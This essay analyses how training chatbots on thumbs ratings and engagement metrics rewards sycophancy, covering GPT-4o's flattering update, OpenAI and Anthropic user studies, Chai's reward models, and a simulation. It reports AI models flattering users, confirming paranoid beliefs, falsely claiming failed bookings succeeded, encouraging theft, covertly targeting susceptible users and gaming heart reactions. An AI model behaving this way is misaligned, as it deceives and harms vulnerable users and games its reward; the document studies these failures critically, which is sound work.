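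Test users liked a model that many people ridiculed within days of its release, possibly because a person in an A/B test sees only the praise for their own ideas and may well think they deserve it. After the release, people could compare screenshots and see that the model praised everyone just as highly. The loudest critics may also have been a different sort of user from those who click the thumbs buttons.

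Withdrawing HH did not remove all the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that chief executive Sam Altman had included among the updates he called "too sycophant-y and annoying". They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was live for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of these cases, and such reports do not establish how much the chatbot contributed to any of them.

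### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later it promised to test for sycophancy before launches, take hands-on testing more seriously and let some users opt in to try models early. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the A/B results were good. By August it said it had "changed how we use feedback", though it did not explain how.

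The promise to block launches is the most useful of these, because it lets someone overrule the satisfaction signals. Long-term satisfaction would help only if OpenAI measured it by something other than return visits, because HH did well on those too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, announced a "Code Orange" over competition, and that a linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

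The episode is good evidence that training on approval data can reward flattery in a live product, as it does in the simulations described later. It is less clear how much of the problem the thumbs reward caused. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and it has not published a comparison of the update with and without that reward. Employees were more definite, telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

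How much attachment contributed is unknown. People with no bond to ChatGPT also enjoy hearing that their ideas are brilliant, and OpenAI has not said whether attached users cast a disproportionate share of the votes for flattering replies. The number of attached users gives a rough idea of how much their votes could have mattered.

### Emotional use on the platform

A month before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published two studies of emotional use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) first examined more than 3 million real conversations. To protect privacy, nobody read them, and software labelled each one for 25 emotional cues, such as loneliness, signs of dependence, or the chatbot's use of a pet name.

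The team compared a random sample of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken version, with "power users", who were among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Emotional cues were more common among power users, and some were more than twice as common.

Even among power users, emotional cues were concentrated in a few people. Among about 6,000 who spoke mainly English, most showed any given cue in hardly any conversations. The top tenth showed the cues regularly, and a small number of people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over the following weeks, emotional cues stayed level or declined for most users and increased for a minority.

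The team also surveyed 4,076 people. Power users were slightly more likely than other respondents to call ChatGPT a friend and slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority of both groups considered it a friend. Those who did had more conversations that the software labelled emotional, which gives some support to its labels. The survey was an optional pop-up on the website, so it missed anyone who used ChatGPT only on a phone, and voice mode was at first available only on phones.

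The comparison between voice and text shows how usage figures can mislead. In an earlier sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. When the researchers assigned people to voice or text at random, they found no clear evidence of such a difference, which suggests that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. A product manager who saw only the first result might have concluded that voice makes people emotional.

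### The four-week trial

In the second study, the researchers recruited 2,539 people, gave them ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use them for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Only 981 completed the study. The researchers had randomly assigned each person one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three tasks (personal topics, practical topics or a free choice), so those who finished formed nine groups of about 109 people.

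Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. By the end, participants were on average less lonely but socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT.

The table separates what the random assignment tested from what the researchers only observed.

| Comparison | Result | Can it show cause? |
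|---|---|---|
| Text, neutral voice or engaging voice | No significant effect in the revised analysis | Yes, for those who completed the trial |
| Personal, practical or free topics | No significant effect in the revised analysis | Yes, for those who completed the trial |
| More or less time spent by choice | More time went with greater loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and less socialising | No |
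| Before and after the month | Less loneliness, less socialising | No |

The first two rows differ from the results that OpenAI and MIT originally announced. Phang and colleagues reported that people with a voice version were less lonely and less dependent than people with text, after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment is risky because the version may affect how long people talk, and the engaging voice with free topics was the most common combination among the heaviest users. Comparing only people who spent equal time can then remove part of the effect or create a false one. In October 2025, Fang, Liu and colleagues revised the account in the full report of the trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), and found no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

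The finding about heavy use received the most attention. The 10% of participants who used ChatGPT most socialised less and had become more dependent on it by the end of the study. Across all participants, the correlation between time spent using ChatGPT and change in socialising was −0.217, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. People who socialised less at the start also went on to use ChatGPT slightly more, so some of the correlation may arise because isolated people use it more. One of the researchers told Platformer that these were "correlations from a preliminary study" (*How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*).

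The dependence figures have two further weaknesses. The researchers first measured dependence at the end of week one, so they missed any that developed in the first few days. More than 60% of recruits did not finish the trial, which would create another selection effect if those who disliked the chatbot were more likely to drop out.

Researchers on the study suggested to colleagues at OpenAI that ChatGPT prompt people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, and the idea lapsed for months. The critics were right that the trial had not shown that heavy use causes harm. But a reminder that users can dismiss inconveniences them very little, so OpenAI hardly needed proof of harm to justify adding one. It introduced break reminders in August 2025.

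### OpenAI's estimate of attached users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". Hill and Valentino-DeVries put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, so 0.15% would be 1.2 million people. The 2025 figures appear to be OpenAI's latest published estimate.

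The figure is closer to a count of dependent users than of attached ones. OpenAI looked for signs such as exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. A person who is fond of ChatGPT but still sees friends would not count. This may be why the estimate is so far below the Elon result, in which about 6.5% of American adults online would miss their AI "a lot". Software also cannot detect a bond the user never mentions.

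The estimates can also be too high. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 0.1% of users fit the description, and the software catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of all users, nearly half of them wrongly. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

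Even so, the estimate makes it unlikely that ratings from strongly attached users alone made the April update flattering. If 0.15% of users were this attached and each gave 50 times as many ratings as anyone else, they would still supply only about 7% of all ratings, so ordinary users must have rewarded flattery too. The estimate came six months later, when ChatGPT had a different default model, and milder attachment may be far more common. But a small group of devoted users affects the totals much less on a general assistant than on a companion app.

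### The removal and return of GPT-4o

That small group became much more visible on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) recorded the sequence in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. OpenAI gave users no transition period, and existing conversations with GPT-4o reopened in GPT-5. The next day, after many complaints on Reddit, Altman said GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. People with free accounts did not get it back.

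*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed an emotional bond, for example by calling the model a friend, and 13% described relying on it for work. One student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Someone who ran a creative business complained of losing a working partner without notice.

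The posts came from 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, so the most active protesters influenced these percentages most. Lai also argues that the loss of choice turned private complaints into a collective protest. Many posts demanded the right to choose a model, but the study compared the wording of posts at one time, so it can show only an unsurprising association between talk of lost choice and talk of rights, not that one led to the other.

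*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger study, sorted about 57,000 posts from the movement by main theme. Experiences with GPT-4o made up 14.9% of posts, and views of how OpenAI had behaved made up 15.3%, which supports the point that the protest was partly about the company. As with Replika's 2023 change, a company that attributed all the anger to attachment would have misunderstood many of its customers.

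Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Altman as saying that attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work had been a mistake. He also told reporters that "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025).

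In 507 difficult conversations that suggested emotional reliance, clinicians working with OpenAI found 42% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI chose the conversations and defined what counted as undesirable, and it did not ask whether users felt helped. Still, some of the warmth that users missed may have been behaviour the clinicians marked down.

### The retirement and the 0.1% figure

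On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that business and education customers could keep using it in their customised chatbots until 3 April. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth, and that it had since added controls for warmth and enthusiasm to newer models.

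Fifteen days may not count as "plenty of notice", and the protests resumed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that during a live podcast with Altman, a host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Other people tried to rebuild their companion through OpenAI's developer service, where the model was still available. One loyal user, Estrella, credited GPT-4o with helping him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. "Getting rid of it is evil," he said in a Wall Street Journal story excerpted in OODA Loop's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*.

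Low use was only one of OpenAI's reasons for retiring GPT-4o. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a reprint of the Journal's story, says officials told internal meetings that the company had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that the model had been credited with large jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. If both reports are right, OpenAI retired one of its most successful models, by the usual measure of daily users, partly because of its effects on some users.

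Quiroz-Gutierrez converts the 0.1% figure to about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, while To Vima says it could be hundreds of thousands. More importantly, the figure may understate how many users preferred GPT-4o, because only people who paid at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. If, for illustration, 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. Others may have preferred the model but not enough to keep selecting it.

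The protest was a poor guide to how many users wanted GPT-4o, because thousands of messages can come from a few hundred people. The usage figure was a better guide, but it counted Estrella the same as someone who would hardly notice the change. OpenAI could not learn from either one whether the people who stayed with GPT-4o were better off for it.

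## Claude: how users rated conversations that could mislead them

OpenAI's usage figure counted the people who chose GPT-4o but did not measure what the model told them. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, compared users' ratings with the content of the conversations they rated. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs or lead them into choices they would not otherwise make. They measured how common these were in 1.5 million ordinary conversations, and how people rated them in a separate sample of more than half a million.

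Claude is a general assistant like ChatGPT, so most of these conversations had nothing to do with companionship. About 40% involved software development.

### Three risks and four aggravating factors

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered to the extent that they believe false things, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. One conversation rarely shows whether this has happened, because it seldom includes what the person valued beforehand. The team therefore mainly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk of this happening.

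Claude can distort users' beliefs by confirming something false or claiming to be certain about something nobody could know. In severe cases, Claude replied "CONFIRMED" to users who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were plotting against them. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt. For example, Claude treated a glance or the timing of a text as proof of love. Claude usually agreed with a false claim the user had brought and seldom invented one itself.

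People hand over value judgements when they ask Claude to decide what is right, or whether someone is a good person, and accept its answer. Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, without asking what the users wanted from the relationship.

People hand over actions to Claude when it makes personal decisions or writes personal messages for them. Some users asked for the exact wording of nearly every text to a romantic interest, and Claude supplied it, along with instructions such as to wait three or four hours. Requests for code or routine work emails did not count because they involve few personal values. In its summary of the study, Anthropic stresses that users actively sought such replies, with questions like "what should I do?", and usually accepted them with little resistance.

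The researchers also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely: treating Claude as an authority, attachment, dependence, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis. They rated attachment as mild if a user looked forward to chatting with Claude or thought of it as a friend. They rated it as at least moderate if the user preferred Claude to other people for emotional support, or if the user's self-worth partly depended on what Claude said. They did not count heavy use alone as dependence.

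### How common the risks were

The main sample contains 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The analysis was automated to protect privacy. A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as coding help, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on every risk and aggravating factor. The table gives approximate rates across the whole sample.

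| Risk or aggravating factor | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements handed over | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions handed over | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Attachment | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Dependence | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |
| Treating Claude as an authority | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

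Severe cases were rare, but their likelihood depends heavily on the topic of conversation. At least one risk reached the moderate level in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Conversations on a companion app are mostly personal, so a similar analysis of such an app would probably find higher overall rates than Claude's. Other models may also agree with users more or less readily than Claude does.

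All these figures rely on one Claude model's judgement of conversations with Claude. As a check, the team compared the model's labels with those of a person who had labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. The two agreed exactly in 74% of cases and were within one level in 96%. A one-level difference can matter because the analysis of user ratings counts moderate cases as risky but not mild ones.

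### Risk and attachment

Conversations with stronger attachment were generally more likely to carry a moderate or severe risk, though risk rose more steadily with dependence and vulnerability. The researchers also found evidence of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, there was evidence that a user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, or about 270, that a user regretted an action. The true numbers are probably higher, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

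Among the risky conversations, these signs of harm became more common as attachment increased. They were most strongly linked to attachment and to treating Claude as an authority.

This does not show that attachment makes people easier to mislead. The same software rated both attachment and risk from the same text, and a conversation of 200 exchanges gives it more chances to find both. Loneliness could also lead people both to become attached to Claude and to ask it to settle personal questions.

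The great majority of attached users had bonded with Claude itself rather than with an invented character, as happens on many companion apps. They most often used it in place of a therapist, though romantic relationships were also common. Some kept files of shared memories and anniversaries to restore a partner in a new chat. In one group of moderately attached users, Claude was the only or main emotional outlet, and about half of them called this a problem but continued.

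### What users marked up and down

When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic receives the conversation and keeps it longer than an unrated one. Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8% had a thumbs-up. They chart the rate for each risky group and describe the differences in words.

| Group of rated conversations | Share with a thumbs-up |
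|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk, for each of the three kinds | Above average |
| User had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| User regretted a value judgement taken from Claude | Well below average |
| User regretted an action taken because of Claude | Well below average |

Users who regretted sending a message tended to rate the conversation negatively, while users who had come to believe in a conspiracy tended to rate it positively. Some people who acted on false beliefs lost money, damaged relationships or got into legal trouble, and most of them still held those beliefs. A company can therefore use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to find harm that users have noticed, but harm that users mistake for insight will look like success. A reward model trained on the same ratings would tend to favour the replies that caused this unnoticed harm.

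However, the contrast is partly due to how the researchers defined the groups. They counted a harmful action only if the user had expressed regret or said it did not reflect their own judgement. Someone who sent the same message and was pleased with it would not be counted. People who have just written "you made me do stupid things" are unlikely to then give a thumbs-up, so the low ratings do not show that users generally recognise harmful advice.

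A false belief could count if the user simply expressed conviction, for example by writing "I'm convinced now", and people who write that are probably pleased. Software also decided which beliefs were false, and it could not check a claim about, say, a user's husband. Even so, the high ratings matter in practice, because the thumbs ratings would not have alerted Anthropic to these conversations.

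The result for value judgements is the weakest. These cases also required regret, and the researchers found no examples while developing the software to detect them. The software also found none in the 1.5 million ordinary conversations, so the cases it flagged in the rated sample are doubtful.

The category of regretted actions also includes regret about using Claude at all, such as when someone writes that they keep coming back although they know they shouldn't. This is a sign of dependence, and some of the low ratings may come from these users. If so, dependent users do sometimes give a product low ratings, at least when they already want to use it less. The analysis does not separate them from people who regretted a message.

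### Other explanations for the higher ratings

Timing could explain part of the higher approval of risky conversations. The share of all conversations with a thumbs-up rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and risks also became more common, especially from June. Risky conversations were therefore more likely than others to come from months when approval was higher overall.

If risky conversations were three times as common from June 2025 onwards as before, about 81.2% of them would get a thumbs-up even if risk had no effect on users' ratings. That is 1.4 points above average. Timing alone cannot produce a gap of more than about four points, because no month's approval rate was above 83.7%.

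Sharma and colleagues report that the pattern was consistent across all subject areas, which makes the topic of conversation a less likely explanation. Topic could matter because people give lower ratings when code does not run, so personal conversations might look better than average whatever Claude said in them.

The researchers also compared each subject's monthly popularity with how often its conversations were risky. For mental health and psychology, the correlation was 0.92. This could mean that riskier conversations attract people, but any two figures that rise over the same 14 months will correlate, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate users' preferences from changes in who gave feedback.

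Users weren't asked to rate a safer alternative, so a thumbs-up does not show that they preferred a risky reply to a safer one. The rating also applies to a single reply, while the software assessed the whole conversation up to that point. Some users may have been approving of a useful last answer in a conversation that had gone wrong earlier.

Users' choice of which conversations to rate could also skew the results. Anthropic notes that people are more likely to rate a conversation that is notably helpful or notably bad. Mild risks of distorted belief appeared in about 5% of rated conversations in November 2025 but in fewer than 2% of ordinary ones a month later, which suggests that the rated sample is unusual. The researchers also examined each conversation separately and did not track users, so they could not correct for a weighting effect.

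The judgement effect is another possible explanation, since attachment was associated with risk. The researchers appear to have had the data to look for it, because they had also rated this sample for attachment. But neither the main analysis nor the appendices give thumbs-up rates by attachment or dependence. The appendices show only how common each was among rated conversations each month.

### A test of a reward model

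The researchers also tested whether a reward model would favour risky replies. Anthropic had trained the model, which was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies.

Opus 4.5 first wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that could lead the chatbot to go wrong, such as a dubious claim or a plea to be told what to do. The team gave these to a smaller model, with instructions to validate users and give firm directions, and kept the 360 most likely to draw risky replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each without those instructions, and Opus 4.5 judged which replies were risky.

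The researchers took larger and larger sets of these replies and used the reward model to select the highest-scoring one from each. This imitates training, because a larger set gives the reward model more influence over the result. The share of selected replies that were risky barely changed as the sets grew. It would have risen steadily if the reward model tended to score risky replies higher, so the model neither encouraged nor discouraged such replies much.

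In some individual cases it scored them clearly higher. One user, who had a report due and had not eaten by one in the afternoon, asked the chatbot to "just decide for me". A reply with firm orders to stop, eat and then work for 45 minutes scored 0.838. Another reply that also advised eating first but left the decision to the user scored −0.139. If Anthropic's scores follow the usual formula for reward models, that gap implies about 73% of people would choose the orders.

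That preference seems fairly harmless, since the user had asked for a decision and the advice was to have a snack. Sharma and colleagues also found that Opus 4.5 sometimes judged two replies with identical advice differently because only one added a phrase such as "but you know best". The overall result therefore mixes serious risks, such as confirming a paranoid belief, with differences in tone.

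The test is even less informative about attached users. The team included signs of vulnerability in some prompts but did not deliberately add signs of attachment, so the test did not show how the reward model would score replies to someone who had told Claude they loved it.

Users gave risky conversations above-average ratings, while the reward model's scores were roughly neutral between risky and other replies. Training for honesty and harmlessness may have offset some of the influence of users' approval, but the two tests are too different to be sure. Neutral scores are not enough to make a chatbot resist requests for risky replies, so a company that wants resistance has to train for it in some other way.

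Anthropic later found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. The company created artificial training examples from the situations where this was most likely, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often in relationship advice as Opus 4.6. Other differences between the two models may account for some of the improvement. But unlike training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, this method does not depend on users noticing that Claude has flattered them.

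## Training on user feedback: Chai's live app and a simulation

A companion app can also train on what users do, without needing ratings. Chai, whose users talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures, has done this since at least 2023. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) described the method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*.

### How Chai labelled replies

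Chai's main goal was retention, which it measured as the share of new users who sent a message on day 30. Because each test of retention takes a month, the team used mean conversation length (MCL) as a quicker stand-in. For *m* conversations, where |C| is the number of messages the user sent in each,

MCL = (|C₁| + |C₂| + … + |Cₘ|) / m

The team also had to label individual replies as good or bad. Ratings were of limited use because few users gave them and 84% were the maximum four stars. In a blog post on the method, Chai reported that users rated about 1% of its 70 million daily replies but regenerated about 20%.

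Irvine and colleagues therefore tried labels based on whether the conversation continued. In a conversation with *L* replies, reply number *i* gets the label

y = 1 if i ≤ L − K
y = 0 if i > L − K

where *K* is the number of messages the user must send after a reply for it to count as good. (The published formula gives one reply both labels, so this version follows the paper's explanation in words.) With K = 1, a reply counts as good if the user sends anything afterwards, and only the last reply in each conversation counts as bad. A second kind of label counted a reply as bad if the user regenerated it, and a third required a good reply to pass both tests.

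The team trained a small language model, called the reward model, on millions of labelled replies to predict the chance that a new reply would be good. Each time a user sent a message, the chatbot wrote *N* candidate replies, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted chance, a method called best-of-N sampling. Chai usually used four candidates, because 16 made conversations longer still but cost four times as much to generate. The chatbot itself did not change, so users saw only replies it might have written anyway.

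### What the A/B tests found

The paper's summary reports that conversations grew up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%, but the detailed results do not include the 70% figure. The largest gain they give for a reward model alone is 51%, with four candidates. Using 16 candidates added about 14%. Together, the two gains would come to roughly 71%, which may be the source of the 70% figure.

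For the retention test, the team assigned groups of at least 10,000 new users different reward models, or none, and followed them for 30 days. The table shows the change compared with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Regenerated replies | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
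| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of new users would otherwise have been active on day 30 (Chai has not published the real share), a 30% increase would bring that to 13%.

The table does not support the summary's claim that the increase in conversation length "translates to" the increase in retention. The reward model that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. The one trained on regenerated replies raised retention twice as much while barely lengthening conversations. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the other two models may be equally good, but the one that lengthened conversations most was probably worse than both. Conversation length was therefore a poor measure even of retention, which was Chai's own goal.

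### An angry answer that counts as a success

Suppose a user tells a character she is going to bed. If the character wishes her good night and she closes the app, that reply is the last one, so with K = 1 it counts as bad. If the character instead complains that she always abandons it, she may write back angrily. The character then apologises, and she closes the app. The complaint counts as good because she replied to it, and the apology counts as bad because she didn't.

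With K = 2, which Chai used in some later tests, the complaint would also count as bad, because she sent only one message after it. But if she had argued for longer, as some people did in the goodbye experiments, it would have counted as good. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* predicts that appeals to guilt will prolong conversations more when users are more attached. If so, many of the messages wrongly labelled good in this way would come from conversations with attached users.

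The label can also be wrong in the other direction. Chai limited non-paying users to 70 messages a day, and many conversations stopped at exactly that length. The last reply before the limit would count as bad even if the user wanted to continue.

The training data may also give heavy users more weight. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's conversations had ten messages or fewer, while 0.1% had more than 5,000. The longest 0.1% therefore contained more messages than the shortest half. Every reply can become a training example, but with K = 1 each conversation supplies only one bad example. Irvine and colleagues don't mention limiting how many examples each person supplied. Without such a limit, the good examples would come disproportionately from Chai's heaviest users.

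The Chai researchers left conversations of more than 100 messages out of the mean conversation length (MCL) because a few very long ones made the average unstable. The longest conversations could therefore influence the reward model without counting in the main test of whether it worked.

### The case that users simply preferred a livelier chatbot

The results may mean that the original chatbot was dull and the reward model picked its livelier replies. That is a simpler explanation than the chatbot learning to manipulate users, which Irvine and colleagues do not report. Chai had built the chatbot on GPT-J, a small model from 2021, and trained it on novels because ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. A model that weak often writes incoherent or repetitive replies, and choosing the best of four would remove many of them.

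The regeneration and star-rating results support this explanation, since both suggest that users stayed because they got fewer bad replies. People mostly regenerate a reply because they dislike it, so a reward model that avoids such replies should make the chatbot more pleasant, and this produced most of the gain in retention. Training the reward model to avoid one-star replies lengthened conversations by about 9%, whereas training it to seek four-star replies had no clear effect.

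Chai also tested several chatbots on its platform and found that some moderation could raise retention, although heavy-handed moderation seemed to spoil the experience (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, 2023). Chai's relatively low rate of manipulative replies in the audit of goodbyes also fits the simpler explanation.

However, a livelier chatbot may also be harder to stop using. The 30-day test recorded whether people came back, which could be explained by an increase in either liking or wanting. Nobody asked them whether they were better off.

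### Chai's training since 2023

Chai has since trained on engagement more directly. According to a timeline on its website, in May 2023 it used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot itself to earn more reward, "to decrease the probability a chat session ends". A month later it had a reward model trained on 100 million signals to reduce regenerated replies and lengthen sessions. It credits newer training methods with raising engagement by 20% in 2024 and 15% in 2025. In November 2025 it began research on larger models to increase revenue and screen time, and it reports that both rose by 25% the next month.

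Chai reported these figures itself and did not publish details of the tests. They still matter for interpreting the 2023 results, because users' preference for a less dull chatbot becomes a weaker explanation for higher engagement as the models improve. Replacing incoherent replies with coherent ones can raise engagement only up to a point. Later gains could come from better stories and characters, or from replies that make it harder to stop, and Chai's figures cannot separate the two.

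*Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a Chai paper on combining several models in one conversation, acknowledges that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest". It proposes average time spent per visiting user instead, but that is no better a measure of well-being.

The business has grown too. Chai (2026) put its yearly revenue at $100 million in July, when Apple was reviewing its app. Its chief executive, William Beauchamp, believed the latest version was the company's safest so far.

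### A simulation with a few easily swayed users

Chai's tests compared averages across thousands of people, so they could not show whether the chatbot treated some users worse than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied that risk with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training. Another language model simulated the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. They treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with new conversations.

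At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful behaviour. In one setting, they asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as drinking, gambling or theft, and rated it highly if it encouraged the behaviour. It learned to do this within a few rounds. It told a pharmacist with a gambling habit that taking medication from work to sell was "more like a temporary loan". In another setting, the chatbot learned to claim it had booked a flight or a table when the booking had failed, because users who could not see the error rated it higher.

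The researchers then made most of the simulated therapy users sensible, so that only a minority, whose profiles described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, still rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original, presumably because the tests contained nothing to trigger the behaviour.

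The researchers tried adding safety examples to the training data and using another model to remove harmful conversations, but these fixes helped only partly and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

### Why targeting a minority pays

Suppose good behaviour earns an average reward of *r* from every user. Exploiting a susceptible user earns *a* more, where *a* is above zero. If *p* is the share of users who are susceptible, the average reward is:

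Good behaviour with everyone: r
Exploiting only susceptible users: (1 − p)r + p(r + a) = r + pa

The second is higher for any *p* above zero. A smaller minority makes the gain smaller but never removes it.

This depends on the chatbot being able to tell the groups apart. If it cannot, it has to exploit everyone or no one. Suppose other users lower their rating by *b* when it tries to exploit them. Exploiting everyone then raises the average rating only if *p* is greater than b / (a + b), which is half of all users when *a* and *b* are equal. A chatbot that knows less about its users therefore gains less in ratings from exploiting them.

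Williams and colleagues tested how much information the chatbot needed to target susceptible users. When they replaced the descriptions of gullibility with favourite colours, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest, it learned to target people who liked red even faster. When both groups sent identical opening messages, it had to identify the susceptible users from the rest of the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users, but also in 20% of those with other users.

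Those error rates would matter much more if few users were susceptible. The chatbot's gain would be 0.75pa − 0.2(1 − p)b. If half of all users are susceptible, the gain is positive if *b* is less than 3.75 times *a*. If only 2% are, *b* has to be less than about 0.08 times *a*, so other users would have to barely mind the attempts. The 2% result therefore depended on clear cues in users' profiles. A companion app that stores what users have confided over months may well have such cues. The standard form of Chai's 2023 reward model had far fewer, because it used only about the last 200 words of a conversation.

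### How realistic the simulated users are

The researchers instructed some simulated users to reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse, then tested whether the chatbot would learn through training to find and exploit them. The simulation did not test whether real people would reward this behavior. The researchers also chose the figure of 2%, so it doesn't estimate how many real users are susceptible.

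Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users give feedback like this. That is plausible, since people in the Claude study gave above-average ratings to conversations that had left them with false beliefs. But those ratings do not show that anyone would reward a therapist for encouraging theft, and the simulated users were probably more extreme than most real ones.

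The training procedure may also have made a small group easier to exploit, because it used only the best-rated and worst-rated sixteenths of conversations. If all the exploited users were among the highest raters, 2% of users could supply up to 32% of the positive examples (2 ÷ 6.25). In a live app, the weighting effect can give a few devoted users similar influence.

In other ways the simulation may understate the risk. The therapy conversations lasted a single exchange, so no bond could form. The researchers tried training over as many as ten exchanges, but this training was too unstable to increase the harm much. However, the simulation also left out the eventual consequences of harmful advice, which could drive real users away. A man whose chatbot encouraged him to keep gambling might run out of money, blame the app and delete it.

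The basic result also held for three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest more than three times the size of the original chatbot. When all users rewarded harm, all three became much more harmful.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later studies, including two with real users at Meta, have tested parts of this result. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. The most heavily trained version received 28% more hearts than the baseline. The biggest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

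That version had also learned to exploit the signal. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot began to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Chai's label would have discouraged this, because it counts a goodbye that ends the conversation as bad, but it could encourage the character to try to keep the user from leaving. The faults to expect depend on what the company counts as success. Han and colleagues did not examine whether the chatbot treated vulnerable users differently.

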